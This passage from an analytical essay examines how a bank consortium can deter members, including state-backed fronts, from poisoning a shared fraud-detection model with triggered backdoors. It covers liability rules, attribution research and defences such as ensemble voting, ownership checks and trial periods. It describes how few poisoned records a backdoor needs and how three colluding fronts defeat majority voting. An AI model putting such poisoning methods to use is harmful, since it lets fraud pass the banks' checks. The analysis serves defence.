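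Under strict liability, Bank D pays for whatever arrives through its account. This gives it a reason to protect the account. Say that better security costs 20,000 euros a year and cuts the chance of such an intrusion from 5% to 1%. Without the need to prove intent, the consortium completes the punishment with a probability of 0.38. The security is then worth buying if the charge is at least

20,000 / (0.04 × 0.38), or about 1.3 million euros.

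That is a fifth of the 6.7 million needed to deter a deliberate poisoner, because Bank D only has to pay for some software and training rather than give up 2 million in fees. Charging a hacked bank the full 6.7 million would make it even more careful but could frighten honest banks away.

Fault-based liability spares a victim that took reasonable care. The consortium might require members to keep their keys in secure hardware and have two employees approve each upload. It would then penalise a hacked bank only if the bank had broken these rules, so Bank D would have good reason to follow them but little reason to do more. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) also points out that a fault rule controls how carefully people do something but not how often they do it. For example, Bank D might give 200 employees permission to upload when ten would do, which adds risk even if all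 of them follow every rule. Strict liability makes the bank bear that extra risk.

Under a fault rule, Bank C can also poison the data itself and claim that it was hacked. If this excuse works half the time, the bank's chance of punishment falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and the penalty needed to deter it doubles to 13.3 million. Bank C could even plant traces of an intruder to make the claim convincing.

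Investigators also had to consider whether a contributor had been hijacked in the XZ Utils case. According to Przymus and Durieux, Freund wrote that either the contributor was directly involved or somebody had severely compromised the contributor's computer. He thought the second explanation less likely, because the account had publicly discussed supposed fixes for problems that the backdoor caused. An intruder could plausibly upload one file overnight, but is much less likely to answer questions about it for weeks without the account's owner noticing.

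The consortium can make it harder for Bank C to falsely blame an intruder by requiring it to prove the intrusion with access logs that an outside company stores. It can also reduce the charge for banks that report a break-in before anyone has found poison in the model. A real victim benefits from reporting early, but to get the reduction Bank C would have to expose its own backdoor before collecting the fees it planted the backdoor to earn.

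These measures suit the combination suggested earlier, a modest charge for false records and the full penalty for deliberate poisoning. A hacked bank would pay the modest charge of about 1.3 million regardless of its precautions, less a discount for early reporting. Insurance could cover this charge. A bank that can't support its claim to have been hacked would pay the full penalty, so some victims with poor records will still pay too much. As with any milder penalty, the contract should specify in advance which evidence leads to which sum.

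### Checking who joins

Identity checks at entry would make expulsion and lawsuits more effective. Participants at a July 2025 meeting on software supply chains stressed the importance of identifying who develops and provides software (*S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, 2026). For ten banks, such checks conflict very little with confidentiality, because the banks joined to keep their customers' records private and already know one another's names.

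Other consortia need anonymity more. Patients with a stigmatised illness might not join under their own names, and a company might not want competitors to know that it needs help with fraud. Friedman and Resnick make a similar point about online support groups for people with AIDS.

Their solution allows each person one pseudonym that can't be replaced. An applicant proves who she is to an intermediary and hands over an encrypted pseudonym. The intermediary checks that she hasn't had one before and signs the new one without being able to read it, much as someone might sign the outside of an envelope with carbon paper inside. The applicant removes the encryption and shows the signed pseudonym to the other members. They can confirm that it is valid, but neither they nor the intermediary can connect it to her. She should wait a while before using it, or the intermediary could guess from the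 timing which new pseudonym is hers.

If the consortium expels that pseudonym, its owner can't easily come back, so expulsion becomes a deterrent again. But nobody can sue her or damage her reputation elsewhere, and somebody planning a single attack doesn't care about returning. A large enough deposit can still deter such a person. Alternatively, the intermediary could keep a record of who owns each pseudonym and reveal it only after an independent panel has confirmed the poisoning. This allows lawsuits, but somebody could steal the record, and an innocent member could be exposed.

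All these arrangements depend on what the intermediary counts as one person. Friedman and Resnick warn that somebody could collect several pseudonyms by borrowing other people's identities. Companies make this easier, since one owner can legally register ten, each with genuine papers. The intermediary would therefore have to check who ultimately owns and controls each company. This would only raise the cost of a new identity (I in the formula), because the real owner can hire people to pose as owners. A passport check might have stopped a hobbyist from inventing Jia Tan, but an organisation able to spend more than two years on the persona could probably have obtained a passport for it.

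## State-backed participants

An organisation that can maintain a false identity for more than two years may well be working for a government. Suppose a foreign government secretly controls Bank F, one of the ten. Bank F has real customers and saves money with the joint model like the other banks, but it will poison the data if the government tells it to.

### How a sponsor changes the calculation

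Bank C planted its backdoor for 2 million euros in fees. Hershkovitz expects governments to have other aims, such as weakening trust in AI-assisted intelligence or putting financial institutions under stress at a politically sensitive moment. Bank F's sponsor might want its agents' payments to pass ten banks' fraud checks, or it might want to disable those checks in a crisis. An outsider can only guess what either aim is worth to the sponsor. If it is worth 50 million euros and the sanction probability is 0.30, the penalty would have to be about 167 million, ignoring wrongful punishment. That is 25 times the 6.7 million that deters Bank C.

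The sponsor can also repay Bank F's fine, so that the bank's managers lose nothing and the sponsor pays an average of 2 million for something worth 50 million. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020), a study of American criminal charges against state-linked hackers, mentions an experiment at Israeli day-care centres in which a fine increased the behaviour it was supposed to discourage, because people treated it as a price. A government with a large budget could easily see a consortium's fine the same way.

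Bank C's managers might at least worry about prosecution, but people who work for a government can usually stay where foreign police can't arrest them. Hinck and Maurer counted 93 people whom the United States had publicly charged since 2014 over hacking or influence operations with suspected state backing. Police had arrested only 6% of them.

Governments can also wait longer for a return. If Bank C discounts future money at 10% a year, a backdoor that will pay 50 million in five years is worth about 30 million to it today. A government that discounts at 2% would value the same backdoor at about 45 million. Patience normally helps deterrence, since a patient member cares more about the years of membership it could lose, but here it also makes the sponsor more willing to plant a backdoor and leave it unused.

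Hershkovitz thinks these dormant backdoors create a "deterrence deficit", because defenders who don't know about a backdoor can't threaten anyone over it before it goes off. That overstates the problem a little, since a threat to punish whoever turns out to be responsible can deter a poisoner even if nobody has found the poison yet. But if the sponsor uses the backdoor during a serious conflict, other governments will probably have imposed most of their sanctions already, so being identified would bring few further penalties.

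### Which fears rest on real cases

Hershkovitz wrote his memorandum for a project supported by Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry. Much of what he writes about states is a forecast. His best-documented example is Pravda, a Russian-linked network of more than 180 fake news sites. Investigators found 922 links to these sites in the Russian edition of Wikipedia and 580 in the Ukrainian one.

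This shows that a state-linked group will put false material where AI developers are likely to collect it. Hershkovitz goes further and says the network successfully poisons training data. His evidence is that chatbots gave no warning when people asked about the network's claims, but the chatbots could have found those claims through a web search rather than in their training data.

He also writes that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents to state-aligned contractors and companies, citing mostly technical papers and surveys. His named examples of governments using outsiders are the destructive NotPetya malware and a Wikipedia editing campaign linked to China. These support the idea that states work through proxies, but neither involved planting a backdoor in a model. The threat to a confidential consortium is therefore an inference from what governments do elsewhere,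 though a reasonable one, since Bank F would need only a few hundred records and already has permission to submit them.

### Punishing the front and pressing the sponsor

If the other banks catch Bank F, they can keep its deposit, expel it and sue it, but they can't fine the government behind it. *Honing Cyber Attribution* notes that governments can hide their part in an attack by delegating the work, and that gaps in international law make it harder to hold them responsible. Only other governments can impose sanctions on the sponsor, expel its diplomats or charge its officers.

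Let V be the value of the backdoor to the sponsor and S the consortium's penalty, which the sponsor repays. E stands for whatever else the sponsor loses once the front is exposed. With probability s, other governments then connect Bank F to the sponsor and act, at a cost to the sponsor of G. The threat works only if

V ≤ q × (S + E + s × G).

If V is 50 million euros, q is 0.30 and S is 6.7 million euros, the terms in brackets must add up to 167 million euros. If E is zero and s is 0.2, governments would have to impose costs of 800 million euros in response to a backdoor in a fraud model.

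The consortium has little influence over s or G, because governments have other interests to weigh. *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Goldsmith and Williams, 2018) cites a press report that the US Treasury Secretary blocked financial sanctions over a huge Chinese hacking campaign because he feared they would disrupt trade talks. Even an arrest may not lead to lasting punishment. Hinck and Maurer describe Nima Golestaneh, an Iranian who was arrested in Turkey and extradited to the United States, where he pleaded guilty to hacking an engineering company. President Obama then pardoned him as part of the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme.

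Criminal charges also require evidence that prosecutors can show in public. Hinck and Maurer point out that courts often can't use intelligence material, and that presenting it may reveal how an agency obtained it. The consortium could give prosecutors Bank F's signed uploads and sealed records without revealing anyone's spying methods, but those files would implicate only Bank F. To connect the bank with a ministry, prosecutors would need something like an intercepted message or an informant, and intelligence agencies prefer to keep such evidence secret.

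### Three views of cyber attribution

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue that "attribution is what states make of it". Earlier discussions had treated it as a technical problem that investigators could either solve or not. Rid and Buchanan describe it as reducing uncertainty on three levels. At the tactical level, investigators examine how the intruder got in. At the operational level, they combine the technical evidence into an account of the attack, and at the strategic level they ask who was responsible and why. How much certainty a government needs depends partly on the political stakes.

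One investigation can therefore justify some responses by the ten banks but not others. The banks might be sure enough of Bank F's role to suspend it, fairly confident that somebody paid it, and quite unsure which government did. Hinck and Maurer note that a government that has privately reached a conclusion must still decide whether to announce it.

Lindsay (2015) argued in *Tipping the Scales* that the difficulty of attribution depends on the value of the target. Defenders will spend more on finding and punishing whoever attacks something important, so anonymous attacks should be common against minor targets and rare against major ones. On this view, the many unpunished minor hacks are weak evidence about whether threats can prevent a major one.

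Lindsay's argument is more encouraging for power grids than for fraud models. An intelligence agency is unlikely to assign its best people to losses of 4.5 million euros spread over nine banks, and a sponsor could limit its use of the backdoor to avoid attracting such an effort. If it used the backdoor to disrupt ten banks at once, a serious investigation would follow, but perhaps years after the poisoning. Investigators would then need the sealed records and access logs, which the consortium might not have kept.

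Nye (2017) thought in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* that the comparison with nuclear deterrence was misleading, because much hostile activity online is closer to crime, which states deter only imperfectly. He listed four ways to discourage it: threatening punishment, denying success, entanglement (the attacker depends on what it would damage) and norms. He argued that problems of attribution don't greatly hinder the last three.

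Denial clearly fits that description, but the other two depend more on attribution in a consortium. Bank F uses the shared model too, so a sponsor that ruined the model would hurt its own bank. A backdoor mostly avoids this harm, because the sponsor knows the trigger and can have Bank F check for it separately. Norms can restrain a government that has accepted them or wants a good reputation, but its reputation suffers only if others learn or suspect what it did.

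### Could a state hand over a nuclear weapon anonymously?

The strongest case that a state can't hide behind a proxy comes from research on nuclear terrorism. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) asked whether a government could attack an enemy by secretly giving terrorists a bomb. They split this into two questions: whether investigators would identify the terrorist group, and whether investigators could then identify its sponsor.

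The first part of the study used the Global Terrorism Database, which records ordinary terrorist attacks. According to a review published by ISSF, a forum for scholarship on international security, investigators identified the attacker in only 40% to 45% of all cases, but the share rose with the number of deaths.

| Type of attack | Share traced to a perpetrator |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 deaths | 40% |
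| High-casualty attacks | 73% |
| 10 or more deaths, in the United States or a major ally | 97% |

The figure for small attacks comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group. The 73% figure comes from the Belfer Center's policy brief *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*.

Lieber and Press argued that finding the sponsor would be easier still. Few countries sponsor terrorism, few terrorist groups have several sponsors, and only one sponsor, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. They concluded that giving terrorists a bomb would invite the same devastating retaliation as using it directly.

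The data come from conventional attacks, so the conclusion about nuclear ones is an extrapolation. It is still fairly robust, because even a 40% chance of being identified would frighten most governments if the penalty were nuclear retaliation.

Almost none of the conditions that make this argument strong hold for poisoning. A nuclear explosion is impossible to miss, but Hershkovitz expects a poisoned model's failures to look like ordinary errors. Attacks are attributed more often when they kill more people, which suggests that poisoning would be investigated less, since it may kill nobody. Terrorist groups often claim responsibility for their attacks, but Bank F never would. There would also be many possible sponsors, because any government can produce a few hundred false payments. And no government would threaten massive retaliation over a fraud model, so even a high chance of identification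 might not be enough to deter a sponsor.

### Do charges and sanctions change what states do?

The most discussed test began in May 2014, when the United States charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets from companies including Westinghouse and US Steel. According to Hinck and Maurer, these were the first American charges to state openly that a foreign government had played a role in hacking. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not hack to steal commercial secrets for their own companies. Security companies then reported a significant fall in Chinese thefts from American firms.

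Other events between the two dates may also have contributed to the agreement. In June 2014, Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had helped military hackers steal aircraft designs. Later reporting suggested that Chinese officials took his arrest more seriously than the charges against the officers. In April 2015, the US Treasury adopted rules allowing sanctions for hacking, and that August *The Washington Post* reported that the United States was preparing to use them against China. Even if American pressure produced the agreement, nobody can tell how much of that pressure came from the charges.

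It's also unclear how much hacking really fell. Goldsmith and Williams think two other causes are more likely to explain the apparent decline: Chinese hackers became better at hiding, and Xi's anti-corruption campaign stopped some officials and soldiers from hacking for private profit. Security companies can count only the intrusions they notice, so their figures would fall whether hackers gave up or got better at hiding.

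By late 2017 and early 2018, researchers were reporting that theft of trade secrets was rising again. Some thought the hacking had moved from the Chinese army to the Ministry of State Security. In December 2018, the United States charged two hackers, whom it linked to the ministry, over a 12-year campaign and accused China of breaking the agreement. Twelve allied governments issued supporting statements.

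#### The case against indictments

A week later, Goldsmith and Williams called the policy "a magnificent failure", judging it by its public aims and the public record. They argued that a travel ban and some embarrassment for a few individuals could hardly outweigh commercial gains worth billions. In another article, they doubted that the two governments had ever agreed on what the 2015 text meant.

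They also argued that naming a culprit without punishing it can make matters worse, because other potential attackers learn that the victim has lost a great deal and either can't or won't respond. A consortium could make the same mistake by announcing that Bank F had planted a backdoor and then letting the bank remain a member. Hinck and Maurer describe the opposite risk, that a government that regularly brings charges may seem to tolerate whatever it leaves uncharged. Both arguments are plausible, but they rest on reasoning about what attackers infer, not on measurements.

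The evidence that hacking continued weighs against the claim that charges stopped it, but less against the claim that they reduced it, because there might have been even more theft without them. To measure the effect, researchers would need a good estimate of what China would have done without the charges. Comparing countries doesn't solve this, because prosecutors bring more charges against the countries that hack most. Studies of police and crime had the same problem.

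#### What defenders of indictments reply

Most defenders answer that deterring the state was never the only aim. John Carlin, who oversaw the early cases at the Justice Department, presented charges as one of several tools for disrupting and deterring state hackers (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2019). A Justice Department official made a similar defence in FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019). In *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, Bund (2020) compared the 2014 charges against Chinese officers with charges from 2020 and found that the United States was now also addressing audiences beyond China's leaders.

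Hinck and Maurer, who make the most detailed case, think charges are useful mainly because they disrupt hackers' work, help allies act together and show which behaviour a government considers unacceptable. But they agree that, on the record up to 2019, charges did not seem to harm foreign governments enough to make them stop. Goldsmith's co-author reached a similar conclusion in Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers*, written after the 2020 charges.

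Publicity may even provoke a government. Russian military intelligence hacked international bodies that were investigating doping in Russian sport and the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal. Hinck and Maurer interpret this as an attempt to discredit the investigators, which suggests that Russia responded to public shaming with more hacking.

The United States has kept bringing charges. In March 2025, the Justice Department announced cases against 12 Chinese nationals, including two police officers and eight employees of i-Soon, a private company that allegedly sold hacking services to Chinese security agencies. That July, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, whom American prosecutors accused of hacking for Chinese state security, when he travelled to Milan. The arrest shows that a contractor who has been charged can be caught abroad, but not that his alleged employers hack any less.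 If anything, the i-Soon case suggests that Chinese agencies were still hiring such contractors after a decade of charges.

### What exposure still costs

A sponsor can still lose something when investigators expose its front. In November 2017, American prosecutors charged three people who worked for Boyusec, a Chinese company that researchers had linked to the Ministry of State Security. Hinck and Maurer report that the company disbanded a month later. Publishing several Russian officers' names also helped an investigative group find a vehicle register listing 305 suspected members of their agency. Karim Baratov, a hacker for hire who had worked for Russian intelligence officers, received a five-year prison sentence in the United States after his arrest in Canada.

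A front company is often easier to replace than a trusted position in a consortium. Boyusec's staff could have started work at another company the next day, but replacing a licensed bank with years of good standing in a consortium takes much longer. Suspicion can also spread to other companies from the same country. In 2024, the US Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software, saying the Russian government could influence the company. Kaspersky denied being a threat.

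In the bank example, suppose that replacing Bank F would cost the sponsor 10 million euros, and that losing access to the model and other joint projects would cost it 20 million. Suppose also that five other companies from the sponsor's country would each lose 10 million in business because other banks became wary of them. E is then 80 million. Together with the fine, this deters the sponsor from any backdoor worth less than 26 million, even if no government acts. To deter the backdoor worth 50 million, governments would have to impose a cost of 400 million instead of 800 million.

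Exposure therefore seems likely to discourage a government from risking a valuable front for a small gain, but much less likely to stop an operation that the government considers important. It also matters more to a sponsor that wants foreign business for its companies than to a country already under heavy sanctions, which has little left to lose. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky advise the United States to concentrate its threats on its most deterrable adversaries, as their model implies.

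### Measures that don't depend on fear

If the consortium can't rely on threats, it has to make poisoning harder. Hershkovitz recommends several layers of defence, records of where data came from, and plans for working with a model that may already be partly compromised. Three measures are particularly relevant to a member like Bank F: checking who owns each applicant, limiting each contributor's influence on the model, and keeping newcomers' data out of training for a time.

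#### Ownership checks

An ownership check has to establish who ultimately owns the applicant, who appoints its directors, who lends it money, and whether any government can give it orders. The consortium would have to repeat the check whenever the owners changed. This would expose poorly disguised front companies and reveal when several applicants belong to the same owner.

An ownership check wouldn't reveal a private promise between a minister and a chairman. A government could also avoid the check by recruiting an employee at Bank D, whose ownership raises no suspicion. The check would be hardest on small applicants, which may struggle to pay for the lawyers, and on companies with legitimate reasons to keep their investors private.

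#### Limits on each contributor's influence

The consortium has to limit the contributor's influence on decisions, because a quota on records would achieve little. If the consortium accepted only 100,000 records from Bank F instead of a million, Bank F could still include the 300 or so false ones that a backdoor might need.

One defence is to train several models on separate parts of the data and decide by majority vote. Hershkovitz lists this among those already common in fraud detection. Suppose the consortium divides the ten banks into five pairs and trains one model on each pair's records. The system blocks a payment if at least three of the five models classify it as fraudulent. Bank F can plant a backdoor in its own pair's model, but the other four are not trained on its data.

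The results below assume that each clean model has a 0.8 probability of recognising a given fraud and that the models make their mistakes independently.

| Fronts, each in a different pair | Chance of blocking a fraudulent payment that contains the trigger |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| One | 82% |
| Two | 51% |
| Three | 0% |

A state gains little from a single front organization, even if nobody finds the poison or identifies the culprit, but three fronts defeat the system completely. The limit must therefore apply to each owner rather than each account, which makes ownership checks more valuable than they would be without the limit. If two applicants share an owner, the consortium can put them in the same pair.

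The independence assumption is optimistic, since models trained on similar data tend to miss the same frauds. Hershkovitz adds that attackers can design poison that works on several types of model, although here they would still have to get it into several pairs' data. The main drawback is that each model learns from two million records instead of ten million. Bank A and Bank B's model may easily detect a fraud that only those two banks have seen, but the other four models can outvote it. A strict limit on influence therefore reduces the benefit the banks joined to get.

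#### Trial periods

The consortium could let a newcomer use the model for two years while keeping the newcomer's records out of training. During that time, the consortium could audit the records and monitor the newcomer's behavior. This would discourage an impatient poisoner, because at a discount rate of 10%, a two-year delay reduces the value of a backdoor by nearly a fifth. At the government's rate of 2%, the reduction is only 4%. The person behind the XZ Utils backdoor did useful work for more than two years before planting it.

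During the trial period, the other banks would go without the newcomer's honest data. If those data are worth 3.6 million euros a year to them, as Bank C's were in the earlier example, a two-year trial costs them 7.2 million euros. That may be worth paying if the consortium uses the time to examine the records, but waiting alone does little to keep out a state.

#### Excluding members by nationality

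A simpler policy is to refuse every applicant from a country whose government the banks distrust. Suppose 20 banks from that country apply, and one of them is a front. The policy keeps out the front and 19 honest banks. Each honest bank forgoes savings of up to 4 million euros a year, and the consortium misses fraud that passes through that country. The policy may also be illegal, depending on where the consortium operates.

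A rule that excludes applicants from countries the consortium distrusts may not keep out the government it is aimed at. A sponsor that knows the rule can buy a company in a country the consortium trusts, or bribe someone who works for an existing member. The rule would then mostly exclude honest applicants.

Blanket exclusion also weakens the threat of exposure. Exposing Bank F would cost its sponsor money partly because other companies from the same country would lose business. If consortia have already excluded those companies, exposure can no longer cause that loss. In the example above, this would remove 50 million of the 80 million that exposure costs the sponsor, and the largest gain that the threat deters would fall from 26 million to 11 million. Checking each applicant's actual owners takes more work, but it lets honest banks from that country take part, so their government still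 has business to lose if Bank F is exposed.
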